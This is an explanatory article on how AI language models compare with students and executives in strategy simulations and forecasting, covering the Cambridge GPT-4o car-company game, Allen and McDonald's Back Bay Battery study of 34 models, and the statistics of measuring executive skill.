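# Measuring AI against human executives at strategic planning and business forecasting

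## What a test of strategic ability has to measure

Alan Turing told Claude Shannon at Bell Labs in 1943 that he did not want to build a powerful brain. "All I am after is just a mediocre brain," he said, and gave the president of AT&T as his example. His machine would take in facts about commodity prices and stocks and answer the question "Do I buy or sell?" Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) retell the story from Andrew Hodges's 1983 biography of Turing in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, and write that Turing was describing what we would now call an AI chief executive.

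Researchers now ask Turing's question about language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. A language model that also acts through software tools, for instance by placing orders or changing prices, is called an agent. Researchers have had these systems run simulated companies and a real shop, write advice for experts to grade, and forecast how companies will fare. They have compared the results with those of students, managers and executives. Most of the published comparisons used models that their makers have since replaced. The comparisons also measured different things, so a good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on another.

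### Strategic decisions

Scholars of business strategy reserve the word "strategic" for the small share of management decisions that commit resources under uncertainty, shape long-term performance and are hard to undo. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, collect five features of such decisions from that literature. A supermarket chain considering whether to build its own warehouses for home delivery faces all five. The decision is complex, because the warehouses pay off only if prices, product range and the delivery fleet change with them. The stakes are high for the whole company. The commitment is partly irreversible, since a half-finished warehouse sells at a loss. Feedback is slow and noisy, because the results take years to arrive and a recession or a rival's price war may affect them in the meantime. Finally, the chain has no close precedent for estimating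 the odds of success.

*What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, an article on the foundations of the field, instead defines a decision as strategic when it is interdependent with the company's other current decisions, with the decisions of other economic actors, and with future decisions, regardless of how important people think it is. No simulation can supply high stakes, and Allen and McDonald themselves omit that feature from their table of which existing tests capture which parts of strategy. If interdependence is enough, a classroom exercise can contain a fully strategic decision, but only if it includes rivals who respond.

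On either account, chess and Go are not adequate substitutes for business, although programs beat the best humans at both long ago. The moves are complex, interdependent and irreversible, but the rules never change, and the programs got good by playing millions of games, while nobody can practice entering the same market millions of times.

### Choosing, noticing and forecasting

The term "strategic skill" often covers three abilities: noticing that an opportunity exists, choosing a plan and carrying it out, and forecasting how things will turn out. The first two depend on the third. Csaszar and colleagues call this last ability strategic foresight, the capacity to judge uncertain, high-stakes business outcomes accurately before they happen.

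Rosenzweig (2013), in *What Makes Strategic Decisions Different*, sorts decisions by whether the decision maker can influence the outcome and whether success means doing well or doing better than others. A private investor who picks a stock cannot improve the company afterwards and need not beat anyone, while an executive who launches a product can influence the result and has to outdo competitors. Rosenzweig argues that confidence that looks excessive can help the executive bring about the result, but only harms the investor. If he is right, the most accurate forecaster in a company is not necessarily the best person to run it.

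Noticing an opportunity is harder to test because most tests supply the options, such as two ventures to rank or a fixed set of budgets to fill in. In practice, someone has to come up with those options. For *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* (2020), Yang, Christensen and colleagues interviewed 262 chief executives and other senior managers and scored their companies' habits from one to five. One item was whether the company actively searches its surroundings for opportunities or waits for a threat or a bad year. Carrying out a strategy was scored separately. Companies with very structured habits in one respect could be quite unstructured in another, and how clearly a company had formulated its strategy had no significant correlation with how systematically it put that strategy into effect. These scores measure habits rather than talent, but they are a reason to doubt that a single number can measure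 every part of strategic ability.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, was the most accurate forecaster in a tournament that Csaszar and colleagues held on live crowdfunding projects, ahead of every human participant, but it did worse than the average MBA student in Allen and McDonald's company simulation. The two studies used different people and tasks, so comparing them shows little about why the results differed, but anyone who read only one would get the wrong general impression of the model.

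### Skill and luck in an executive's record

A company's performance is the obvious measure of its chief executive's strategic ability, but it is weak evidence because an executive makes few strategic decisions, the company has only one history, and much of that history is luck. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) write in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* that, for organisations trying to learn from the past, "history is not generous with experience". The geographer Jared Diamond (2026) points out that researchers cannot experiment by moving chief executives between companies at will, and that earnings depend on the year, the company and the industry as well as on the person in charge.

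Researchers instead use statistics to divide up the variation in company profits. They first account for the year, the industry and the company, then credit the chief executive with any remaining variation that coincides with a change of chief executive. In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza showed that this method can credit chief executives with variation that is due to chance. When he replaced the profit figures with random numbers, chief executives still appeared to explain 13.3% of the variation, compared with 17.7% in the real data. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% of the variation was a chief executive effect that could clearly be distinguished from chance.

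Simple arithmetic explains the artefact. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017), a replication, covers 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies over 20,348 company-years, which is fewer than six years per executive. The executives add 2,228 free terms to the analysis beyond those for the companies. Each free term explains, on average, about one part in 20,348 of the variation in random data, so 2,228 of them explain 11%, the same figure the paper found when it used random numbers. With a method better suited to executives nested within companies, the effect was 0.1% in the random data and about 22% in the real data.

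Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that more realistic assumptions about chance lead back to the original conclusion. The two sides disagree about how to model luck. Quigley and Graffin drew new random numbers for each year, so their method would still mistake lasting luck for skill, for example when a competitor slowly collapses during one CEO's tenure. Even the 22% figure is an average over thousands of people, so it doesn't identify which of them are skilled.

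Outsiders do seem to mistake luck for skill. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) examined American companies from 1965 to 2008 and found more lasting high performers than chance would produce, but chance alone produced enough of them to fool many observers. *Hiring Lucky CEOs* (Amore and Schwenen, 2022) found that good luck raises a chief executive's odds of getting the top job at another company. But boards can see some skill in advance, though it takes hundreds of careers to show this. *Board Predictive Accuracy in Executive Selection Decisions* (Quigley, Wowak and Crossland, 2020) covered 766 chief executives and found that those given above-market pay at the start tended to perform better later, although very high initial pay did not bring matching results.

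A worked example gives the scale of the problem. Suppose every strategic decision turns out either right or wrong, and an executive is right 60% of the time. How many decisions would an observer need to tell this person from a coin? The observer wants a coin to pass the test no more than 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and wants the executive to pass it 80% of the time (80% power). The formula is in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

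N ≥ [ (1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5) ]² ≈ 153

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. At ten strategic decisions a year, making 153 takes about fifteen years, far longer than the data above cover for a typical chief executive. It takes 37 decisions to distinguish an executive who is right 70% of the time from chance, and 617 for one who is right 55% of the time. If a machine is right 60% of the time and a person 50%, and they face separate decisions, it takes about 305 decisions from each to tell them apart.

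All of this overstates how much the record can show. It treats the decisions as independent, although they are strategic partly because they depend on one another, and it assumes that someone can tell afterwards which ones were right.

### Four kinds of test

Since the record of a career will not do, researchers have built substitutes, each of which buys something by giving up something else.

A simulation puts the player in charge of an invented company and lets years pass in minutes. One complete play is called a run. Researchers can repeat runs hundreds of times from the same starting point, whereas a real executive has only one history. The horizon, meaning the time between a decision and the outcome that scores it, can be a simulated decade. Csaszar and colleagues object that simulations measure performance against payoffs that are already fixed, and so cannot show foresight about events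 that are still undetermined. Allen and McDonald stress that a first-time player does not know those payoffs and still has to decide under uncertainty. That seems right, but someone designed that uncertainty, and a player who shares the designer's theory of business, perhaps from having read the same textbooks, has an advantage. How much a high score means depends on how well that theory holds outside the simulation.

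Expert grading is much more flexible, because a researcher can ask for advice on any problem and have experienced people mark the answers within days. But the grades don't measure how well the advice would work in practice. Csaszar and others earlier found a correlation of 0.52 between a language model's ratings of start-up pitches and investors' ratings, but Csaszar and colleagues now concede that such agreement could come from shared biases. Polished writing can also hide a wrong answer. Allen and McDonald describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. On a business case beyond the model's competence, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, yet their write-ups got higher marks for quality.

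In a prospective test, researchers record every forecast before anyone can know the outcome. The actual outcomes then determine who wins, rather than the designer's theory or the graders' taste. A forecaster can also answer a hundred questions in the time an executive takes to make one decision, which partly solves the problem of small samples. But researchers have to wait for the outcomes, which pushes them towards short horizons. The crowdfunding projects closed within weeks, whereas it takes years to find out whether a new factory or market has succeeded. Forecasters also don't have to find the opportunity, commit any money or live with the consequences.

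The remaining option is to have the AI run a real business. An agent with a budget, stock and customers has to do the whole job, including dealing with people who haggle or lie, and its mistakes lose real money. But this test has the same problems as judging executives by their records. Nobody can rerun the same month in the same shop under a human manager, and good results from a lucky location look like good management. Sensible owners also keep the sums small, so this test lacks high stakes too.

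### Contamination

A model may do well because its training data included the test, its solution or the outcome. This problem, called contamination, affects the four designs unequally. Published notes explain how to win popular teaching simulations. A forecast of last year's bankruptcies can't test foresight if the model's training text included last year's news, because the model could recall the answer. Researchers can disguise a known case by changing the names in it, as Allen and McDonald did, but this can't rule out every indirect trace. A prospective test is safer because the outcome doesn't exist yet and so can't be in the training data.

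AI answers can also leak into the human results, because since 2023 any participant working unsupervised has been able to put the question to a chatbot. Allen and McDonald told their later students not to do this, but admit they cannot rule out that some did.

### Whom, and what, to compare with

The significance of an AI's victory depends on the human baseline, the people whose results on the same task serve as the comparison. Students are easy to recruit in large numbers and can all work under the same conditions. MBA students also have some business training, but few have run a company, and a course may have prepared them for the specific dilemma in the exercise. Managers recruited online have experience, though it is usually self-reported, and they may not try very hard for a small fee.

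The claim that AI can match executives is about sitting chief executives, who hardly ever take part in tests of it. Response rates of around 10% are common in surveys of them. Yang and colleagues reached 30% by approaching alumni of Harvard Business School, where three of the researchers worked, but they asked for only one telephone interview, and the executives did not know they were being scored. Few would volunteer for a test in which a machine might beat them at their own job. The executives Yang and colleagues interviewed also differed enormously. Some followed a formal, evidence-based process and others went largely by instinct, so even a perfect sample would leave open whether AI should have to beat the average executive or the best.

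Besides a human baseline, a test needs a rule-based baseline, which is a fixed set of decision rules, with no AI model, that runs on the same task. The rules might spend 5% of revenue on research every year and set prices 20% above cost. Suppose a model earns twice as much as a group of managers in a simulation. It may have planned well, or the simulation may reward anyone who leaves prices alone and never borrows, and the managers may have earned less because they kept making changes. The rule-based baseline helps researchers tell which, because it shows what results are possible without skill, as the coin does in the worked example and the random numbers do in Fitza's study.

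Comparing the language model with a fixed rule also helps explain any win by the model over the managers. Csaszar and colleagues note that people often answer the same question differently on different days, and that removing this inconsistency can by itself improve accuracy a good deal. Decades of research comparing simple statistical formulas with expert judgement support the same point. A fixed rule is perfectly consistent but involves no understanding. If it beats the managers by as much as the language model does, consistency is enough to explain the model's lead, and the test has given no evidence of strategic judgement.

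## A simulated car company run by GPT-4o, students and bank executives

In September 2024 the *Harvard Business Review* published "AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs", by Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and Shahzad Ansari of Cambridge Judge Business School and Amal Zahra, a researcher at Mudassir's company, Strategize.inc. The article was based on an experiment that ran from February to July 2024, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). In the experiment, 344 people played a computer game in which they ran an American car company, and so did GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released that May. GPT-4o beat the people on most business measures, but the game's board of directors dismissed it sooner.

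### The game

Strategize had built the game for teaching. Mudassir told A.J. Lawrence, host of the podcast *Beyond 8 Figures*, that he and two other Cambridge academics started the company in 2021 because their students were looking at TikTok in class. They took data on the US car industry, traced how Tesla had grown from nothing into one of its most powerful companies, and built a game from this. The researchers call the game a "digital twin" of the industry, which here means a rather coarse mathematical model fitted to real data on prices, car sales, market shifts and shocks such as Covid-19.

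The player is the chief executive and makes one round of decisions for each financial year. Each round offers more than 500,000 combinations of choices, and no fixed formula wins, according to *AI as boss* from the German technology news site heise online. Much of that variety comes from designing the car. Mudassir put the number of possible designs at 250,000 in an interview in Entrepreneur's *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment*. The player also chooses prices and stock levels. Computer-run rivals make their own moves, and Mudassir says the industry can end up quite different from the real one. The game therefore has some of the interdependence with competitors that makes a decision strategic.

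The player tries to keep the job for as long as possible and to raise the company's market capitalisation, the total value of its shares. A virtual board sets performance indicators, judges the player by them and can dismiss the player, which ends the game. Neither the university's account nor the press reports include how bad the results must be for dismissal. In the battery simulation that Allen and McDonald used, by contrast, the published rules state that players lose their jobs after three loss-making years in a row.

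The human players were students from Asian universities and senior executives of a South Asian bank. Mudassir described them more loosely to Lawrence, including Cambridge students and executives from other industries. He told Lawrence that the idea for the comparison came from a paper he read in April 2024, in which language models played heads of state in simulated conflicts and often started nuclear wars. The paper had no human baseline, so nobody could tell whether people would have done better. Mudassir already had records of people playing his car game, so he connected GPT-4o to it.

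That order of events matters a little, because at least some of the people were playing an ordinary teaching game months before the model existed and didn't know that anyone would compare them with a machine. The game also included lectures on strategy by Cambridge professors, so anyone who watched them had some coaching that GPT-4o presumably didn't have.

### Where GPT-4o led

According to heise online, the researchers compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best executives, and it outperformed them on almost every measure. The measures included profit, market share, product design, stock management and pricing. This was a harder test than a comparison with the average player, and GPT-4o had no special training for the game.

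Mudassir thinks GPT-4o's cars were better partly because people let their own taste in things like car shape affect their designs. The model treated the design as a puzzle, looking for whatever gave customers the most value. This advantage is real but narrow, because ordinary optimisation software is also good at searching a few hundred thousand designs for the best one, if it can estimate what customers want. The published results include no rule-based baseline, which would have shown how much of GPT-4o's lead came from solving such puzzles.

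The five measures on which GPT-4o came first are related. A better car sells more units at a higher price and leaves fewer in the warehouse, which also raises profit and market share. GPT-4o could therefore have led on all five because of a single strength in design.

The size of the lead is uncertain too. Mudassir told Lawrence that the AI's profits differed from those of the very best people by something like 900% or 1,200%, if one set aside its tolerance for risk. Taken literally, that is ten to thirteen times as much profit. A gap that large is a reason to examine the game closely. If the best of several hundred people earned a tenth of the available profit, either they had not understood how the game pays out or the model had found something in the game's equations that no real car market offers. Setting aside risk also leaves out a lot, since GPT-4o was fired for the risks it took.

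### Dismissal after the slump

The game's designers had programmed in a market slump like the one in the Covid-19 pandemic. Customers stopped buying, prices collapsed and supply chains came under strain. After some early successes, GPT-4o had concentrated on short-term growth and profit. It did not change its strategy in time, and the board dismissed it.

McConnell (2025) writes in *Hamza Mudassir on AI outperforming CEOs and creating exec digital twins*, the notes to a podcast interview, that the AI "bet the house". Mudassir told Lawrence that the model took large risks even though its instructions described the situation as real life. The best students grew their companies more carefully and stayed flexible enough to adapt.

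Much like GPT-4o, the bank executives made the mistake of playing aggressively for the short term. They lasted longer than the model, but the board dismissed them before the students, the technology news site TechSpot reported. People often leave this out when they retell the story. *Human brain vs AI: what makes better decisions*, published by Cambridge Judge Business School in 2025, contrasts AI with "human executives, who build in strategic flexibility". In the experiment, the students built in that flexibility, while the executives played more like GPT-4o. The result is therefore weak evidence that coping with a shock takes specifically human intuition.

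Mudassir attributes the failure to GPT-4o lacking the information to respond to Covid "for the first time". But by 2024, when the game was played, the students had lived through the pandemic and GPT-4o's training text included years of writing about it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the game showed real calendar years or disguised them. An attentive player who saw the real years could have anticipated the slump, while one who didn't would have had to recognise what was happening from falling sales, which is quite a different test.

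Some students may also have seen this slump before. Mudassir's impression, according to McConnell's notes, was that executives quickly found a product that sold and then often stopped playing to avoid risking their reputations, while students kept pushing and trying new things. If this means some students started again after being dismissed, the best of them knew the slump was coming. Mudassir's remark also makes the executives a weaker human baseline, because the results of someone who stops early to protect their reputation don't show how well they can run a company.

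### How a policy can win on average and fail in a shock

A chief executive can lead on profit and still be dismissed. Suppose two car makers each earn $10,000 on every car before fixed costs. The bold one has borrowed to build a plant for 100,000 cars a year and has fixed costs of $600 million. The careful one has capacity for 60,000 cars and fixed costs of $300 million. In a normal year both sell everything they make, but in a slump neither can sell more than 50,000 cars.

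| | Bold company | Careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in a normal year | $400 million | $300 million |
| Profit in a slump year | –$100 million | $200 million |
| Average, with a slump in one year out of ten | $350 million | $290 million |

The bold company earns more in nine years out of ten and more on average. But if the board dismisses the chief executive after any loss, the careful executive is safe, while the bold one is dismissed in the first slump. If slumps occur at random, with a one-in-ten chance each year, the bold executive has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of lasting ten years.

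Dismissal also changes who earns more in total, since a dismissed executive earns nothing further. Over n years, the bold executive can expect to make

$350 million × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

before losing the job or reaching the end. Over ten years this comes to about $2.3 billion, against $2.9 billion for the careful one. The bold executive is ahead in any game of up to four years and behind in any longer one. So a statement that one player "made more profit" needs a horizon attached to it, and it matters whether the count is per year in office or over the whole game.

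The example also suggests why a capable player might drift into the bold policy without choosing to gamble. Spare cash and a smaller plant reduce profit in every normal year and pay off only in a slump. A player who does more of whatever raised last year's figures will gradually give up both, and each year's results will seem to confirm that this was right. The company's own record contains no warning until the slump, so the warning has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how other industries have collapsed.

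Caution isn't always better. If slumps came once in fifty years, the bold policy would also win over ten years, even with the same unforgiving board. The Cambridge game contained a slump because its designers put one in, and how much weight a player should have given to that possibility depends on how often slumps hit real car companies.

### Who the "human CEOs" were

The experiment compared GPT-4o with students and senior bank executives playing the role of chief executive, although the article's title presents it as a comparison with actual chief executives. None of the accounts describes a participant as the sitting chief executive of a car maker, or of any company of similar size. The bank executives know a good deal about management, but they don't design cars or set their prices, so they were beginners in this game. The students were better than the executives at keeping the job, which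 suggests that the game doesn't mainly reward the experience people gain as they rise to senior positions.

Choosing the four best players for comparison makes GPT-4o's lead on profit more impressive but its dismissal harder to interpret. If every player, including GPT-4o, had a one-in-three chance of getting through the slump, about 115 of the 344 people would survive it. The players with the best results would almost certainly be among them, since a dismissed player can't add any more to the company's value. GPT-4o, playing once, would have a two-in-three chance of dismissal. The best people would therefore most likely outlast it even if all the players were equally good at handling a shock. Heise online reports that the board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than any of the students, which would be stronger evidence if it covers all the students and not only the best two.

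Many runs would settle this, because one could then compare the model's full range of results with the humans'. But neither the university's account nor the press coverage gives the number of GPT-4o's runs, and Mudassir did not mention it to Lawrence. These sources also omit the measure the researchers used to pick the best students and executives. The player with the highest share value may not be the one who stayed in office longest, for the reasons in the example above.

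Two of the people who ran the test had ties to Strategize, the company that designed the game. Mudassir founded it, and Zahra worked there. Mudassir said his two co-founders were a Pro-Vice-Chancellor of the university, which fits Munir, and the head of the business school's strategy group. The business school disclosed the company's role in its announcement. But Strategize now sells AI-based strategy tools, and Mudassir told Lawrence that he appeared on the podcast partly to find clients. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes it more important that outsiders can check them, which would require the scores, the instructions to the model and the board's rules.

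The results support only a fairly modest reading of the "mostly" in the title. GPT-4o probably did run the routine side of a simulated car company better than some good human players while conditions were steady. But half the aim of the game was to stay in the job, and GPT-4o did worse at that than the people in the comparison. The researchers conclude, more mildly than their title, that AI cannot take over the full responsibility of a chief executive, and they recommend it as an aid to planning and a guard against costly mistakes.

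### A result from 2024

No fuller paper seems to have followed. When Cambridge Judge Business School returned to the experiment in 2025, it still listed only the magazine article as research on it. Nobody has published a repeat with a newer model either. Mudassir told Lawrence that his company had since solved the problem of excessive risk-taking and could now control how much risk a model took quite well, but he gave no results. If he is right, GPT-4o's dismissal had more to do with how the researchers set it up than with any lasting limit of language models.

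Allen and McDonald warn that studies of a single model go out of date quickly, and GPT-4o, the model tested here, was already old by 2026. By June 2026, *CEO-Bench*, a start-up simulation from Princeton, was running sixteen newer models three times each. Those runs did not use the Cambridge game, so how a current model would handle that game's slump is unknown.

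## Investing in a new technology: 34 models and 249 MBA students

The Cambridge researchers tested one model, so their result could be specific to GPT-4o. In a study published in *Strategy Science* in March 2026, Allen and McDonald ran 34 models (21 proprietary and 13 that anyone can download) through the same game and compared their results with those of 249 MBA students. Scores rose from one generation of models to the next until early 2025, when several models beat the average student. After that, the leading companies' most advanced models did worse, largely because they spent on the simulated company's existing product and neglected its planned replacement.

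### Eight years at a battery company

The game is Back Bay Battery, which Clayton Christensen and Willy Shih of Harvard Business School created for teaching. Christensen was known for the theory of disruptive innovation, which holds that successful companies often fail because they keep improving a product for their present customers while a cruder technology gets good enough to replace it. Forio's *Back Bay Battery*, the software developer's description of the game, lists the need to invest while the core business is still healthy as one of the game's teaching aims. Anyone who knows Christensen's theory can therefore guess the game's lesson before the first round.

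The player manages the company for eight rounds, each simulating one year. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established type of lead-acid battery and 20% from supercapacitors, which recharge very fast but store less energy. The customers need power for cars, warehouse equipment and emergency back-up. Each year, the player enters 14 numbers, seven for each product: a sales forecast, a price and budgets for five kinds of research, such as how to store more energy or make production cheaper.

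Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery, and even a very good manager can only limit the loss. Supercapacitors remain a niche product until their performance crosses a threshold that customers care about, and then sales can grow explosively. Reaching that threshold takes several years of steady funding, and a single trial investment almost never pays off. *Back Bay Battery, Inc* (Shih and Christensen, 2008), the briefing for an older version with different batteries, puts the cost of such projects at $1 million to $7 million a year for four to more than seven years. If the current version is similar, the slowest projects would barely finish before the game ends.

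The rules for dismissal also limit how fast a player can invest. Research spending can't exceed 3% of the revenue the player forecasts, so a higher forecast allows more research spending. But players lose their jobs if unit sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, or more than 20% short for more than three years, or if the company makes a loss three years running. At constant prices, a player can increase the research budget by a quarter by forecasting 25% more than the company will sell. They can do this every year without breaking the 20% rule, because selling 100 units against a forecast of 125 is a shortfall of exactly 20%. A player who forecasts double the real sales is dismissed that year, because sales fall 50% short.

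A player who spends only on the old battery can earn good profits for eight years and still leave the company weaker than it began. One who rushes into supercapacitors runs out of the profits needed to pay for them. The best results usually come from funding the new product early but modestly and shifting to it as the old one declines.

### Hiding the game from the models

Because write-ups of Back Bay Battery are public, Allen and McDonald replaced every name that could identify the game. Each year, their program read the figures from the game's web pages and changed the labels before passing the data to the model. The company became "EnergyCo", the old battery "AeroBond Matrix" and the supercapacitor "Quantum Storage Cell". They also reworded the opening briefing.

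To check whether the masking worked, Allen and McDonald asked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to explain Back Bay Battery and how to win it. Four gave detailed descriptions that matched the teaching materials. When asked about the "EnergyCo" simulation instead, four models described a made-up game, two replied that they had no information about it, and none gave advice that would have helped.

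The check confirms that the danger was real and that the new name alone does not lead the models to recall the solution. But the game also gives a model other clues: an old product with four fifths of the revenue, a small research budget and, after a few rounds, a slump in the old business. A stricter check would give the models the whole masked briefing, with several years of figures, and ask which published game it came from.

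Even so, contamination probably does not explain the study's main result. A model that remembered the winning strategy would fund the new product, and the most advanced models did the opposite. Masking may have affected the result in another way, because the students read about supercapacitors, which exist, while the models read about a "Quantum Storage Cell", which sounds much more speculative. A cautious investor might reasonably put less money into that, and Allen and McDonald do not report trying a plainer name.

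### One score from three outcomes

The game does not specify whether students should aim for profit, revenue or growth. Allen and McDonald were just as vague with the models, asking them only to make "the requested strategic decisions for the upcoming year". They judged each run by total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new product in the final year. They used the last figure as a proxy for the company's prospects after the game, and excluded it from total revenue to avoid counting it twice.

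To combine the three, they rescaled each one so that the worst run in the data gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled result = (result − worst result) ÷ (best result − worst result)

The composite score is the plain average of the three rescaled results. The invented runs below show how it works. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the rescaled results are in brackets.

| Run | Profit | Revenue | New-product revenue | Score, equal weights | Score, profit 80%, others 10% each |
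|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (1.00) | 500 (0.33) | 10 (0.05) | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| B | 60 (0.50) | 700 (1.00) | 200 (1.00) | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| C | 20 (0.00) | 400 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Run B wins easily when the three outcomes are weighted equally, but Run A wins if profit counts for 80%. The two runs tie when profit counts for about 62% and the other two outcomes share the rest equally.

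Weighting the three outcomes equally favors growth over profit, because two of them, total revenue and new-product revenue, measure growth. In the models' runs, the correlation between those two was 0.76, whereas the correlation between profit and new-product revenue was only 0.20.

The scale also depends on the most extreme runs. Suppose a fourth run has middling profit and revenue but $2,000 million of new-product revenue, an outlier of the kind explosive growth can produce. B's rescaled result for the new product drops from 1 to 0.1, and its lead over A shrinks from 0.37 to 0.09, even though both runs' actual results are unchanged. Allen and McDonald warn that scores from different sets of runs are not comparable and that readers should consider the composite alongside the three outcomes.

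### A rise until early 2025, then a fall

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, two early OpenAI models, scored well below the students. GPT-4o, which the virtual board dismissed in the Cambridge game, beat the average student in this one. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, scored highest. OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came next. Most of the downloadable models, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, did much worse, and their scores showed no clear trend over time.

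GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 fell below the student average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which Allen and McDonald added in December 2025. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made fairly high profits but sold very little of the new product. The explanations they had to write each year show that this was deliberate. GPT-5 paused all research on the new product in one round, citing "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it was preserving its limited capital for the core business.

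These models also tended to lose the job earlier, so they missed whole years of revenue. This explains only part of their low scores, because their revenue was low relative to their profit even in the years they kept the job.

The same models were better than their predecessors at most other things. Allen and McDonald compared the game scores with results on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Up to early 2025, models with higher GPQA scores also ran the battery company better, but among later models this relationship reversed.

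Some models in the weaker group are not more than six months newer than the best players, although Allen and McDonald describe the group that way. In their list of model versions, o3 and o4-mini are both dated 16 April 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 is dated a month later. Yet o4-mini came second and o3 finished below the students. Part of the apparent decline over time is therefore a difference between the companies' lighter models and their most advanced ones.

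### Without dismissal, and with a stated goal

A manager who fears dismissal may avoid risky investments, so Allen and McDonald also ran the game in its basic mode, which has no dismissals. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and earned little from the new product. The dismissal rules therefore can't be the whole reason for their caution.

But GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, moved up to first place, while o3-mini, the winner under the normal rules, did noticeably worse. Allen and McDonald found that o3-mini had owed much of its success to cautious prices, which kept it in the job. It had invested very little in the new product, and in many runs it still finished with about $50 million of new-product revenue. Its top score in the main test thus came more from avoiding dismissal than from investing boldly in the new product. GPT-5.2's first place is also hard to reconcile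 with the idea that the newest models have generally become worse at strategy.

Allen and McDonald then restored the normal rules and gave the models the explicit goal of maximising revenue from the emerging technology by the end of year 10 while keeping the existing markets profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but not enough to match the lighter models' scores under the original wording. The lighter models did much worse than before. They spent heavily on the new product, made losses and lost their jobs early.

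The average score fell, but newer models now tended to score higher than older ones. Allen and McDonald infer that the most advanced models follow instructions more literally and that the lighter ones overcommit to whatever goal they are given. The wording of the instruction may have contributed, because the game has only eight rounds. Unless its calendar starts at year three, a model that followed the instruction would have planned for two years beyond the end of the game.

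### A real weakness, or a goal the models never had

Allen and McDonald attribute the results mainly to a bias towards the core business. Two results support this explanation. GPT-5 and o3 kept favouring the old product even when they could not be dismissed, and telling them to build up the new one helped only a little. The vague instructions alone can't explain why they lost to the students, because the students had no stated goal either.

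But the students were taking a course on innovation that covered disruption and the balance between old and new business, which hinted that they should invest. Their teacher was unlikely to assign a game in which the new technology was a waste of money. A model given the same decisions without the course could reasonably treat profit as the general manager's goal, and the advanced models were good at making a profit.

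The 2008 briefing contains arguments for both strategies. The company failed to invest in lithium batteries in time because pressure on prices had made it keep research spending low. But the manager's predecessor lost the job for inflating a sales forecast and then overspending on research. If the current version still includes both stories, a player could take either one as the main warning.

One way to judge a strategy without choosing weights is to ask which result the company's owner would prefer. Run A in the table earned $40 million more profit than run B, but B ended with $190 million more in yearly sales of the new product. Ignoring interest and any difference in the value of the old business, the owner is better off with B if each dollar of those yearly sales adds more than 21 cents (40 ÷ 190) to the company's value when the game ends. A fast-growing business is usually worth far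 more than a fifth of its yearly sales, so even an owner who cares only about money would probably pick B. The manager of A could justify the strategy only by ignoring everything after year eight. Repeating this calculation with the actual results would show how many of the advanced models' runs were mistakes by this standard.

A harder problem for the study is that the new technology in Back Bay Battery always works if a player funds the right kinds of research for long enough, because the game has no random element. Real companies also face new technologies that never become good enough, and a manager who refuses to fund any of them is sometimes right. A player that always backs the new product would do well in this game without judging which technologies deserve the money. To test that judgement, researchers would need versions of the game in which the supercapacitor never crosses the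 threshold and a good player notices and stops funding it.

The study also has no rule-based baseline. A simple one might put a third of the research budget into the supercapacitor's energy storage every year, spend the rest on lowering the old battery's production cost, and forecast that each year's sales will match the previous year's. If such a rule beat both the students and the models, the composite score would mostly measure whether a player funds the new product at all.

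Several of the most advanced models of 2025 favoured the core business in Allen and McDonald's study, and GPT-5 and o3 still did so under both changes to the test. But the ranking depends on the rules, the instructions and the weights, and GPT-5.2 came first when it couldn't lose its job. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the journal issue that contains the study, therefore goes further than the data allow when it says that the most advanced models have become worse at managing strategic uncertainty.

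The cause of the bias is unknown. Allen and McDonald suggest that training for coding and science may have made the models worse at handling uncertainty, and connect this with the argument that AI can only look backward. Neither idea explains why o4-mini, another reasoning model OpenAI released alongside o3, did so much better.

Allen and McDonald hope that developers will use their test to improve models. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues mention the general danger, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A developer who trained a model to score well on Back Bay Battery might produce one that funds every new technology.

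### How good the students were

The 249 participants were second-year MBA students at a leading business school on the US East Coast. Only each student's first run counted, and they spent one to two hours of their own time on it. Their average profit over the eight years was $62 million, and the standard error that Allen and McDonald report implies a standard deviation of about $80 million. A model can therefore beat the average student and still lose to many of them.

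Chatbots could not have helped most of the students, since 169 of them played in 2018 or 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The 80 who played from 2023 onwards averaged about $1.2 billion in revenue, compared with $1.4 billion for the earlier groups, so there is no sign that secret help from AI raised the human scores. By then, the game's developer had renamed the two products, and the classes were smaller. Allen and McDonald reach nearly the same conclusions whichever years they use.

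They treat the student results as context rather than a like-for-like comparison, which is fair given the course, the different product names and the lack of supervision. No executives took part. Managing a real budget might have made them better at sustaining an investment through lean years, or more protective of the existing business that funds the company. In the Cambridge game, the bank executives focused on the short term and lost their jobs before the students did, which hints at the second possibility.

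### Newer models

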